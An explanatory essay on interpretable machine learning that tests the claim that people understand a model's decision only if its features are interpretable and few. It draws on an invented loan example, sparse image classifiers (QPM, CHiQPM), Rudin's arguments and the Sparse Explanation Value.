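# Can people understand a machine learning decision? The claim that its features must be interpretable and few

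## The claim and the terms it uses

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand what machine learning models do and how to build models they can understand. A machine learning model is a program whose rule comes from examples rather than from a programmer. A bank, for instance, supplies records of past borrowers, and a training procedure uses them to fit a formula that estimates how likely a new applicant is to repay. Some models are formulas that fit on one line, while others, such as the deep neural networks that recognise images, compute thousands of intermediate quantities before they produce an answer.

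Researchers have never settled what it means to understand a model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) listed the missing definition among the field's open problems, and according to *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), most work still defines interpretability informally. Many designers nonetheless have firm ideas about what understanding requires, and *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) states one unusually plainly. According to the paper, "a human can only understand the decision of a machine learning model" under two conditions: people must be able to interpret the features, and the model must use "only very few of them" for any one decision. The team built an image classifier to meet both conditions. The group has kept to the second condition in *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025)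 and *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which usually allow five features or fewer for each class, meaning each category the model can choose.

### A loan model with four features

A feature is a quantity that a model uses to reach its output. It may be an input, such as an applicant's income, or a value the model computes internally, such as the output of a detector for needle-shaped bills in a bird classifier. A weight is the number by which a model multiplies a feature. The example used here is an invented bank whose model has four features, and an applicant called Ruth.

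| Feature | Ruth's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income, in tens of thousands of dollars | 4 | +2 | +8 |
| Existing debt, in tens of thousands of dollars | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Years in current job | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Payments missed in the past two years | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| **Score** | | | **0** |

The model outputs a score, and the bank makes the decision by applying a rule to that score. It approves applicants who score 5 or above and refuses the rest. Ruth scores 0, so the bank refuses her. The model is linear, which means the score is a weighted sum of the features. Molnar and colleagues note that this lets a reader interpret each weight as the effect of its feature on the prediction. For example, one more missed payment lowers any applicant's score by four points, whatever else is on the form.

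All four features are interpretable, meaning that the intended reader can state what each one means and recognise it in a new case. Combining them can reduce their number but make them uninterpretable. Suppose the bank's software first blends income and debt into a number z₁, and job tenure and missed payments into a number z₂, and then adds the two. Ruth has z₁ = 5 and z₂ = −5, so her score is still 0, but the model now has two features instead of four. Nobody who reads "z₂ = −5" on a refusal letter learns anything from it. The bank could even treat the score itself as the only feature. Because the number of features is so easy to reduce this way, requiring few features helps only if they must also be interpretable.

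Something similar happens in real models. When Norrenbrock and colleagues trained a model with five features per class on photographs of birds and cars, single features responded to both.

### What "only if" commits its authors to

The claim states necessary conditions. Write U for "a person understands this decision", I for "its features are interpretable" and F for "it uses few of them". The claim is then

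U → (I and F)

and it does not say that I and F together guarantee U. A three-feature model that baffles everyone is no evidence against it. One decision that somebody does understand, and that rests on forty features or on features without a statable meaning, refutes it.

If people understand decisions with two features better than decisions with eight, that shows that fewer features help, but not that features must be few. People may still understand the eight-feature decisions well enough. An experiment could support the stronger claim only if people failed to understand decisions with many features even with enough time, practice and a decent display. One could also argue from the limits of the human mind, which is roughly what Norrenbrock and colleagues do.

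The wording also leaves a defender some room to reinterpret the claim. "Very few" is not given a number, although the paper elsewhere takes an upper limit of between five and nine from research on memory, and aims for an average of five so that the model is intelligible to all humans. A counterexample with forty features would therefore clearly count, while one with eight could be disputed. The phrase "a human" literally means any human, so a single loan officer with twenty years' experience could refute the claim by understanding a decision with many features. A defender might answer that the claim concerns ordinary readers, which seems reasonable but is a weaker claim than the one in the paper.

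### Three places to count

Whether a decision uses "few" features depends on where one counts them.

The traditional way to count features is across the whole model. Ruth's bank has a four-feature model, and adding 36 inputs would make it a forty-feature model, no matter who applies. Designers of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, usually count this way. For example, *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) ties the interpretability of trees to limits on the total number of features, the number of nodes and the depth. A model that uses few features overall has model sparsity.

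We can also count the features behind a single decision. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) objects to the traditional practice of counting features across the whole model, because someone subject to a decision does not care about variables that did not contribute to it. A decision has decision sparsity if few features can account for it, however many the model has. The count depends on what "account for" means. All four of Ruth's features add or subtract something, so counting non-zero contributions gives four. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the applicant with a typical one and counts how many features must take typical values before the decision flips. Suppose the typical applicant earns $50,000, owes $10,000, has four years in the job and has no missed payments, for a score of 11. If Ruth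 had no missed payments and her other features stayed the same, she would score 8 and the bank would approve her, so the count is one. It would still be one in the forty-feature model if the 36 extra inputs added nothing to her score.

Norrenbrock and colleagues count features in a way closer to the first of these methods, by limiting how many have a non-zero weight for each class. They also want the model to use few features in total, because somebody has to inspect every feature to find out what it means. The limit per class therefore serves the condition that a decision's features be few, while the small total helps make them interpretable.

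The last place to count features is the explanation that a person receives. The bank's letter to Ruth might mention only her two missed payments. That explanation has one feature, and it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the output depended on, as long as it does not imply that nothing else affected her score. A letter that blamed her debt would be just as short, but it would mislead her, because if she cleared the debt she would score 3 and the bank would still refuse her. An explanation can be short because the decision was simple or because its author left things out, and the reader cannot tell which from the length alone.

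### Four things "understand" can mean

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that an explanation can leave people falsely believing they have understood, so each of the following comes with a test that somebody could run on the loan model.

**Predicting the output.** Give a person the table of weights and a new applicant who earns $60,000, owes $20,000, has been one year in the job and has missed one payment. The right answer is a score of 3 and a refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this task forward simulation, and they stress that the person must predict what the model will output, whether or not the model is right. There is a formal version in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. Let f be the model, h the person's mental model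 of it, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the person's. The person can predict the model if

h(τ(x)) = τ(f(x))

for an input x. One may translate Ruth's form into everyday terms and then guess the outcome, or run the model and then translate its answer, and the two routes must end in the same place. How well a person can do this is the model's simulatability.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes what would have to be different for a decision to change. The bank would have approved Ruth if she had missed no payments, earned $25,000 more, or stayed five years longer in her job. Missing one payment instead of two would not have been enough, since it would have brought her score only to 4. This is often the explanation a refused applicant wants most, and a person can have a correct one without being able to score anybody else.

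We can test whether people can **spot an error** by changing the weight on missed payments from −4 to +4, showing them the altered table and seeing whether they object. Real data could produce such a weight if the bank had closely helped past customers who fell behind, and most of them had then repaid. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar medical case. Researchers had trained a model with 46 features on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict the risk of death. They found, by reading individual components of the model, that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which had kept more of them alive, and a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have moved them down the queue. Reading one component takes some knowledge of medicine, but much less arithmetic than following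 a patient's prediction through all 46 features.

**Judging whether the reasons are good.** The loan model may work exactly as the bank intended, and Ruth may still have a complaint. She could ask whether a bank should mark down people who changed jobs recently, including those who had been caring for a child. The table shows that job tenure affects the decision, but not whether it should. This test has no answer key, but we can check whether people's verdicts depend on the reasons. Suppose people see two refusals with identical scores, one based on missed payments and the other on the applicant's postcode. If they judge the two alike and cannot say why the difference does not matter, they have probably not understood the reasons.

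Passing one test of understanding does not mean passing the others. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) treats the ability to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs as a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. That may usually be right, but a clerk who has watched the bank refuse nearly everyone with two missed payments will predict many decisions correctly without knowing that income or debt plays any part. There is also some evidence that different kinds of explanation help with different tests. In simulations in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), robust explanations worked best for counterfactual questions and faithful ones for finding out whether a model used forbidden features. Sparse explanations worked best for predicting outputs under time pressure, but faithful ones did equally well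 without it. The value of having few features may therefore depend on the task and the time available, although simulated results of this kind are only a first indication.

Buschmeier and colleagues make a coarser distinction between comprehension (knowing that something is so) and enabledness (knowing how to do something), each of which can be shallow or deep. They add that people often need only shallow understanding. Ruth may be content to know which payments to keep up with, though an auditor would not be.

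### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished three ways a model might be transparent. These distinctions help identify the point of disagreement, and researchers still use them to sort models, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

Simulatability, in Lipton's strict sense, means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Ruth's table meets this standard. Lipton observes that simulatability could refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, and that these can differ greatly. For example, a decision tree that uses only ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant can have 1,024 end points. Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has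 its own intuitive explanation. The version of the loan model with z₁ and z₂ does not meet this standard. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will converge on a single solution. One can prove this for linear models but not for modern deep networks.

No type of model is interpretable just by being of that type. A loan formula with 4,000 inputs may use only multiplication and addition, but nobody could work through it by hand. Lipton concludes that an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead, because a weight can look meaningful yet depend heavily on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include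 old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

In these terms, the 2023 claim combines a requirement from decomposability, that features be interpretable, with one from simulatability, that they be few. If "understand" means strict simulation, the requirement for few features is close to true by definition, and Murdoch and colleagues accept that people can generally simulate a model only when it has few features and a simple underlying relationship. If understanding the parts is enough, that requirement needs a separate defence. Molnar and colleagues state that a user can analyse a model's components without understanding the whole model, though they also think that linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions are no longer very interpretable.

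There are three main views on the claim. Norrenbrock and colleagues hold that a person can understand a decision only if it rests on a few features that already make sense to that person. Others, including Sun and colleagues, hold that a model may use as many features as it needs, as long as each person gets a short and faithful explanation of the decision that concerns them. The third view is that people can understand decisions that rest on many features if they can read each feature's contribution separately.

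## The case for few and interpretable features

Norrenbrock and colleagues state their claim in one sentence and defend it in a few more, so the argument below is a reconstruction of what they seem to mean.

1. To follow a decision, a person has to weigh together all the features it rests on.
2. A person can weigh only a few things together.
3. So a person can follow a decision only if it rests on few features.
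4. A feature whose meaning a person cannot state tells that person nothing about the decision.
5. So a person can follow a decision only if its features are interpretable.

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that a person can consider at most seven items at once, give or take two.

The paper's argument depends mostly on the unstated assumption that a person must weigh all the features together. According to the paper, people can consider about seven aspects at once and "could therefore follow a decision that uses that many features". But the claim also requires that people cannot follow a decision that uses seventy, which follows only if they must hold every feature in mind at once.

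For some purposes, a person does not need to hold all the features in mind at once. A clerk who checks Ruth's score with a pencil writes 8, then 5, then 8, then 0, and at each row needs only the running total and the next contribution. Forty rows would take ten times as long but no more memory. The assumption that a person must hold all the features in mind is more plausible if following a decision means seeing how they bear on one another, for instance that Ruth's missed payments exactly cancelled the points she got for her income. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) favors sparse models partly because they show how variables interact jointly and not just one at a time.

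The premise that people learn nothing from a feature they can't interpret is easier to accept, at least for a bare number such as z₂ = −5. It may be too strong for images, because a model can also mark the part of the picture a feature responded to. Someone who can't name the feature can still learn that it had to do with a bird's head, for example.

### The 2023 image classifier

The classifier starts from an ordinary deep network. ResNet-50, the network behind most of the team's results, computes 2,048 features for every image. Each begins as a feature map, a coarse grid with one number for each region of the picture, and the network averages the grid into a single value. A final layer then turns the features into scores:

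y = Wf + b

Here f is the list of feature values, W is a table of weights with one row for each class and one column for each feature, b holds a constant for each class, and y holds the scores. The model chooses the class with the highest score. The arithmetic is the same as in Ruth's loan table, repeated for each class. An ordinary final layer for 200 bird species has 200 × 2,048 = 409,600 weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues cut the table to 50 columns and about 1,000 non-zero weights, an average of five per species.

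They get there in four steps. First they train the whole network with an added term that they call a feature diversity loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and theirs is

L = L_CE − β Σₚ maxₗ sₗ(p)

where L_CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers, p runs over the regions of the image, and sₗ(p) is the share of feature l's activity that falls in region p, scaled by how active the feature is and how heavily the predicted class weights it. The constant β sets how much the term counts. Leave the scaling aside and suppose there are two features. If both respond only to the bird's head, the sum is 1. If one responds to the head and the other to the wing, the sum is 2 and the loss is lower. A class with five features cannot afford to have two of them detect the same thing. On the team's measure of how far a class's top five features respond in different places, which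 runs from 20% to 100%, the added term raised the final bird model from 46.5% to 72.6%. It also raised accuracy slightly, from 83.4% to 84.0%. The measure concerns location only. A feature for the colour of a wing and a feature for its pattern differ in meaning but would count as overlapping.

The second step selects 50 of the 2,048 features, adding one at a time. The team selected features rather than blending them, partly because selection preserves whatever meaning each feature already had. Blended features would have had the same drawback as z₁ and z₂ in the loan model.

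In the third step, they fit the final layer with a penalty on its weights. A heavier penalty drives more weights to zero, so varying it produces solutions ranging from very sparse to fairly dense. They choose one with at most ten features per class on average, then remove the smallest weights until the average is five.

Last, they freeze this sparse layer and retrain the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to their few remaining connections. Retraining raised the 50-feature model's score on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, from 44.8% to 72.8%. For birds, the score rose from 81.7% to 84.0%.

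The results for ResNet-50, in per cent of test images classified correctly, were as follows.

| Images | Ordinary final layer, 2,048 features | About five per class, chosen from 2,048 | About five per class, chosen from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 classes | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| North American birds, 555 classes | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Aircraft, 100 classes | 91.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Cars, 196 classes | 93.6 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
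| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.1 | 76.7 | 72.8 |

Limiting each class to about five features barely reduced accuracy. On ImageNet it even appears to have improved accuracy, but the sparse model had extra training that the ordinary one did not. Most of the loss in accuracy came from cutting the total number of features to 50, which the team did so that a person could inspect every one.

That second limit also forces classes to share features, since there are only 50 features for 200 species. When each class could choose its five features from the full 2,048, the resulting models still used 719 in total, many of them specific to one class. A feature that responds only to cardinals gives a short but uninformative explanation of why the model chose "cardinal", much like using the bank's score as the only feature of the loan model. A shared feature is more likely to be something like a red wing.

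### Matching features to what people see

Nobody told the network which 50 things to detect, so the team had to find out afterwards. The bird photographs come with labels that people gave them, such as "has bill shape: needle". For each attribute a and feature j, Norrenbrock and colleagues computed

C = (mean of j in images with a − mean of j in images without a) / (highest value of j − lowest value of j)

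If a feature ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 6 on birds with a needle-shaped bill and 2 on the rest, C is 0.4. An attribute counted as present if the annotator had called it probable or definite, and guesses were left out.

In the model they examined, some features matched colours, some matched shapes, and others matched no particular attribute. The feature that matched needle-shaped bills had a non-zero weight for all four species in which more than 30% of the photographs showed such a bill, which is sensible. The aircraft photographs had no such labels, so the team studied one feature by eye and concluded that it detected planes with four engines. They checked this against two four-engined types and found that the feature was weakest where the engines were hard to see, though they say it might be detecting propellers.

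The requirement that features be interpretable therefore counts against some of the classifier's own decisions. If a class uses a feature that nobody can interpret, then by the team's standard nobody can understand a decision for that class, however few features it uses. The team acknowledges that matching every feature to a human concept remains difficult, and says only that a small total number of features makes it more feasible. A high value of C is also limited evidence that a feature matches an attribute, because it shows only that the feature tends to be higher when the attribute is present. A feature that responded to small green birds in general might also have a high C for needle-shaped bills.

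### What the classifier can establish

Norrenbrock and colleagues report no experiments with people, and their checklist marks the questions about human subjects as not applicable. They cite earlier work by Wong and colleagues, who tested sparse final layers on people. Their own evidence consists of accuracy, the spread of features across the image, and how well the features match attributes. These results show that a model can come close to meeting the two conditions with a modest loss of accuracy. They cannot show that the conditions are necessary, because the team never tested whether people could follow decisions that break them.

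The count of five also flatters the model in two ways. It is an average, so some classes use more than five features and others fewer. And a list of five explains a score, whereas the decision depends on a comparison between scores. Suppose the model labels a photograph "scarlet tanager" and a birdwatcher asks why it did not choose "cardinal". The answer lies in the difference

y_tanager − y_cardinal = Σⱼ (w_tanager,ⱼ − w_cardinal,ⱼ) fⱼ + (b_tanager − b_cardinal)

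which involves every feature on either list. If each species has five features and they share none, the birdwatcher must weigh ten features and two constants, more than even the top of Miller's range. To see why the tanager beat all 199 other species might take all 50 features. By the team's own reasoning, then, some of these decisions rest on too many features to follow. A defender could say that people seldom want the full comparison and usually have one rival in mind. That is fair, but it makes the number of features depend on the question someone asks, and the claim was about the decision.

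### QPM and CHiQPM

The group's later models deal with much of this. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, fault the 2023 classifier because its classes have different numbers of features, real-valued weights and a constant each, which makes any two of them hard to compare. QPM, short for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, gives every class exactly five features, with weights of 1 for those five and 0 for the rest, and no constant. A class's score is then just the sum of its five features:

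y_c = Σ fⱼ over the five features j assigned to class c

The 2023 method picked features one by one. QPM chooses the features and assigns five to each class in a single optimisation, and no two classes may have the same five. The optimisation favours features that correlate with their classes, differ from one another and respond to small regions of the image.

The gain is clearest when two classes share four of their five features. The shared features cancel, leaving one feature from each class to compare. In the group's example, a QPM separates Rottweilers from Dobermans only by the head, so it confuses the two breeds when the head is out of view. Someone who had read the two feature lists might have guessed this. That helps anyone trying to anticipate errors, although the researchers, rather than people who had seen only the lists, judged the errors predictable.

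According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, only about 0.13% of the pairs of bird species in QPM differed by a single feature, or roughly 26 of 19,900. CHiQPM (calibrated hierarchical QPM) picks out the classes that the original network treats as most alike and requires most of them to share all but one feature. At the usual setting, this guarantees at least 100 such pairs among the birds. These are still only half a per cent of all pairs, but they are concentrated among the species people are likely to confuse.

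CHiQPM also sets negative feature values to zero, so only what is present in the picture can count towards a class. When the evidence doesn't single out one class, the model can return a set. In one photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the red eye is pale and hard to see. The model detects two features that several black birds share and returns that group, which includes the right species. A user can set how often the returned set should contain the right answer, but keeping the sets interpretable can make them larger. For birds at 95%, CHiQPM's sets held nine species on average, against 2.4 for a standard method that does not keep the sets coherent. At 88%, the two methods' sets were almost the same size.

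| Model | Features per class | Weights | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final layer | 2,048 | Any number | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| 2023 classifier | 5 on average | Any number | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| QPM | Exactly 5 | 0 or 1 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | Exactly 5 | 0 or 1 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

The figures for the 2023 classifier differ slightly from the earlier ones because the group prepared the images differently for the rerun. Stricter limits came with higher accuracy, which suggests that the earlier method chose its features poorly and that a five-feature model could be more accurate than the one it produced.

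In both models, it remains unclear what the features mean. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that QPM learns polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things. They hypothesise that such a feature has one meaning among similar classes and others elsewhere. For example, the feature that separates the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird responds strongly to a red eye in photographs of those two species, but largely loses that connection across all 200 species. They call this evidence anecdotal. If the pattern is general, a reader who has learned from cowbirds that a feature means "red eye" will misinterpret it in more distant species, and so cannot reliably recognise it in new cases.

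CHiQPM improves the features somewhat by adding a loss that encourages all five features of the correct class to respond. This loss raised the score for how well features match the birds' labelled attributes from 3.0 to 3.8. The paper reports no research with human subjects, so it is not yet known whether people find these features easier to interpret.

### Rudin's position

Rudin, probably the best-known advocate of building models that people can read, makes a weaker claim than the 2023 one. She writes that "often for structured data, sparsity is a useful measure of interpretability", and cites the same limit of seven, give or take two. Structured data means tables with meaningful columns, such as a loan file. She adds that interpretability depends on the domain and cannot have a single definition, and that sparsity is useful in some domains but not in others.

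She generally describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys something already known about the domain. A bank might require that the score never fall as income rises, or that the model just add up its features. Neither constraint limits the number of features. She places models on a spectrum, from those where people understand how all the variables relate to each other to those with one light constraint like these. A forty-feature loan model whose score never fell as income rose would be on that spectrum, but by the 2023 claim, nobody could understand its decisions if they used all forty features.

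For complex domains, Rudin recommends case-based reasoning, in which a model shows similar examples to support its answer. She thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She helped develop ProtoPNet, a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, or typical parts learned in training. It can show, for example, that one bird's head looks like another's.

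CHiQPM, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, objects to prototype networks. It grants that they seem inherently interpretable, since they work by comparing pieces of images. But the network is free to learn the features it uses to measure similarity, and earlier studies found that people often cannot predict which pieces it will treat as alike. On this view, people must be able to interpret the space in which the model makes its comparisons, as well as read its last step. The objection seems right, but it also applies to QPM wherever a feature has several meanings.

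Rudin objects more strictly than many of her colleagues to keeping a complicated model and adding a second, simpler one to explain it. If the second model always agreed with the first, Rudin argues, nobody would need the first. If it agrees nine times in ten, it is wrong the tenth time, and users cannot tell when. Even close agreement does not show that the two models use the same features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through its correlations with age and criminal history.

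These arguments count against approximations, but less so against a short explanation that someone reads directly from the working model. She herself notes that a model made of logical rules can be large while each of its explanations is small.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. This counters the objection that sparse models make more mistakes because they throw away information. She reports that in most problems with structured data and meaningful features, complex and simple methods perform about equally well once somebody has prepared the data properly. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The larger improvements came from reading the models, noticing what was wrong with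 the data and fixing it, and the most accurate predictors in the end were sparse.

Her most striking example is a rival to COMPAS. It has three rules. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or has more than three priors. Otherwise predict none. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, and on data from Broward County in Florida the two had similar error rates. An algorithm found the rules by searching for the model that minimises

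(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

Why should such models exist? The usual answer is that a dataset seldom picks out one best model. Let f* be the most accurate model available and consider the set

R = {f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + θ}

of all models that come within some small margin θ of it. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. When the data are noisy or the features overlap, the set can be very large, and a large and varied set has a good chance of containing something simple. Ruth's bank might find that replacing "years in current job" with "years at current address" hardly changes its error rate, and that dropping both costs half a point. Rudin makes a related point about hidden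 patterns. If a pattern is strong enough for a complicated model to exploit, an interpretable one might be able to find it as well.

Both arguments are tentative, and they fail in several cases. A set of models can be enormous and still contain only complicated ones if the outcome depends on many things that each matter a little. Even if a simple model exists, finding it is computationally hard in the worst case, although Rudin's group solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. It also helps that arrests are difficult to predict, because a complicated model then has little room to do better than a simple one.

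Raw images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing alone and no short list of pixels identifies a bird. Norrenbrock and colleagues get a sparse model only by having a deep network compute the features first. Even so, a gap of 3.3 points remained on ImageNet for the 2023 classifier and 0.8 points for CHiQPM. The accuracy of these models also depends on millions of operations before the final layer, which are still as hard to follow. Only the final decision step is sparse, and whether that is enough depends on whether the features mean what their labels suggest.

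Accuracy is also an average over people, so two models that each misclassify 10% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% of them. A bank that replaces a complicated model with an equally accurate simple one loses no overall accuracy, but it may change its decision about Ruth, and the Rashomon argument doesn't address whether it should.

### The cost in fairness

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simple models also harm disadvantaged groups. In their framework, simplifying a model means giving the same score to people with different features. They prove that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and fairer to a disadvantaged group, and that simplifying creates an incentive to use people's membership of that group against them, even if there was none before.

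An invented case shows how this can happen. A bank has 200 loan applicants with the same income, debt and job tenure, 100 each from groups A and B. In both groups, 90% of those with no missed payments will repay, and 50% of those who have missed some will. But 80 people in group A have a clean record, and only 40 in group B do. The bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 75%. If it looks at missed payments, it lends to the 120 people with clean records and gains nothing from knowing their group.

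Now suppose the bank drops missed payments to keep the model short. All 200 applicants look alike to the model, their average chance of repaying is 74%, and the bank refuses everyone. Group membership is now informative, since the average is 82% in group A and 66% in group B. A bank that used it would lend to all of group A, including the 20 with missed payments, and refuse all of group B, including the 40 with clean records. It would treat those 40 people as typical of their group because it no longer looks at their payment records. Rudin's three-rule model does something similar to some people, since it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one who has never committed an offence.

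Defenders of sparse models can reply that the theorem shows only that some more complex rule would be fairer, not that the complicated model a company sells is that rule. They can also cite Rudin, who thinks that people can detect and debate unfairness more easily in a model they can read. She also points out that complexity brings its own unfairness, because staff make typing errors when they enter the data. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Two people with identical histories may then get different decisions by accident.

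These replies are reasonable, but they do not remove the problem for the 40 people in group B. The bank could help them by putting missed payments back into the model, which would still be short with four features. Simplicity conflicts with fairness when a model has fewer features than the outcome depends on. A designer who follows Rudin can add another feature, because Rudin treats sparsity as a useful measure and not as a requirement. The 2023 claim leaves less room to do this because it derives the limit from human memory, which stays the same even when a lending decision has twelve relevant features.

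## The case for a short explanation of a larger model

A bank that finds twelve relevant features could also use all twelve in the model and tell each applicant only about the few that mattered in their case. Supporters of this approach accept that few readers want to weigh a dozen reasons, but they don't think this should limit how many features the model uses. Rudin prefers models designed to be interpretable, but she has co-written some of the main work supporting this approach.

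### How people explain things to each other

The approach fits what researchers have found about everyday explanation. The computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed a large body of this research in 2017, and *Human-friendly Explanations* summarizes his findings for people who design models. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A full account of why a drug failed might mention that the patient had been ill for ten years, had 11 overactive genes and broke the drug down quickly. If the doctor asks why it failed for this patient but worked for a similar one, the answer can leave out anything the two patients share and may be just a single combination of genes.

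People also explain an event by naming one or two of its many causes, and they tend to pick unusual ones. Suppose a student who has not studied fails a course because the teacher asked questions after the student's presentation. The natural explanation is that the student did not study if the teacher nearly always asks questions, but that the teacher happened to ask if this occurs in only two courses out of a hundred. The chapter advises designers to give one to three reasons, however complicated the truth is, except to readers who are debugging a model or who have a legal duty to list every influence.

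This research mostly concerns the explanations people give and prefer, which may not be the ones that help them understand. According to the chapter, people seem to care more about whether an explanation is selective than whether it is true, and they discount explanations that conflict with their beliefs.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations make this contrast explicit. There are usually many altered cases that would have gone the other way, and a common method is to pick the nearest:

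minimise d(x, x′) over realistic x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the applicant's form, x′ is an altered form, f is the bank's decision and d is a measure of distance. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this formula for image classifiers.

The nearest case can be a poor explanation. Ruth scored 0 and needed 5. If d is straight-line distance in the units of the loan table, the nearest form that the bank would approve, realistic or not, has her earning $3,333 more, owing $5,000 less, staying two months longer in her job and missing two-thirds of a payment fewer. Spreading the change over every feature keeps the distance small but produces four odd adjustments. Bender and colleagues make a similar complaint about images. If a photograph is on the borderline between "smiling" and "serious", they would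 rather see a clear change to the mouth than a faint change to unrelated pixels.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun and colleagues avoid this with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), the count applied to Ruth earlier, which ignores how far each feature moves. The typical values come from a reference case, usually the average or most common value for each feature among people who received the other decision. One can compute the count in two directions. Let x be a refused applicant and r a typical approved one.

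SEV− = the fewest features of x that must take their values from r before the bank approves x

SEV+ = the fewest features of r that must take their values from x before the bank refuses r

SEV− is the number of things about the applicant that would have had to be normal for approval. SEV+ is the number of the applicant's problems that would have been enough to get a typical person rejected. The bank's four-feature model gives the following comparison for an applicant called Daniel.

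| Feature | Typical applicant | Daniel | Points Daniel loses by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $50,000 | $20,000 | 6 |
| Existing debt | $10,000 | $20,000 | 3 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Payments missed in the past two years | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| **Score** | **11** | **−6** | **17** |

SEV+ starts from the typical applicant. Two missed payments alone lower the score from 11 to 3, and the bank refuses, so SEV+ is 1. SEV− starts from Daniel. Clearing his missed payments raises his score only to 2, and no other single change does better. If he also has a typical income, his score rises to 8; if he has a typical debt instead, it rises to exactly 5. SEV− is therefore 2, with two equally short explanations. His job tenure can't appear in an explanation in either direction because it is typical, much as people leave shared facts out of everyday explanations.

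Sun and colleagues computed both values for ordinary models not trained to give short explanations. The table shows the averages for linear models and for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| What the model predicts | Features | Linear SEV− | Linear SEV+ | Trees SEV− | Trees SEV+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 14 | 1.18 | 2.27 | 1.21 | 2.66 |
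| Reoffending within two years | 7 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | 14 | 1.16 | 4.27 | 1.19 | 5.26 |
| Default on a loan (German data) | 20 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Late payment on a home credit line (FICO data) | 23 | 2.76 | 1.28 | 3.58 | 1.00 |
| Return to hospital with diabetes | 33 | 1.53 | 1.00 | – | – |

The published figures for boosted trees on the diabetes data are identical to the FICO figures, presumably by mistake, so the table omits them.

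An average this low also means that few decisions can need a long explanation. No decision has a value below 1, so if the average is 1.21, at most 7% of decisions can have a value of 4 or more. By this arithmetic, the boosted trees' SEV− was between one and three for at least 93% of the decisions about income, reoffending and intensive care, and for at least 80% of those about German loans. The FICO results are less favourable, since an average of 3.58 means that some decisions needed four or more changes. In the other direction, changing a single reading for a typical intensive-care patient is seldom enough to produce a prediction of death, and on average it took about five changes.

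A model can also have a low SEV while using every feature. On the income data, a linear model with 88% of its weights at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95. Sun and colleagues trained another linear model to keep SEV+ low. It had no zero weights, but its average SEV+ was about 1.0 and its accuracy was almost the same. This is good evidence that a short explanation does not require a sparse model. However, lowering SEV− from 3.58 to 1.84 for boosted trees on the FICO data reduced their accuracy from 73% to 69%.

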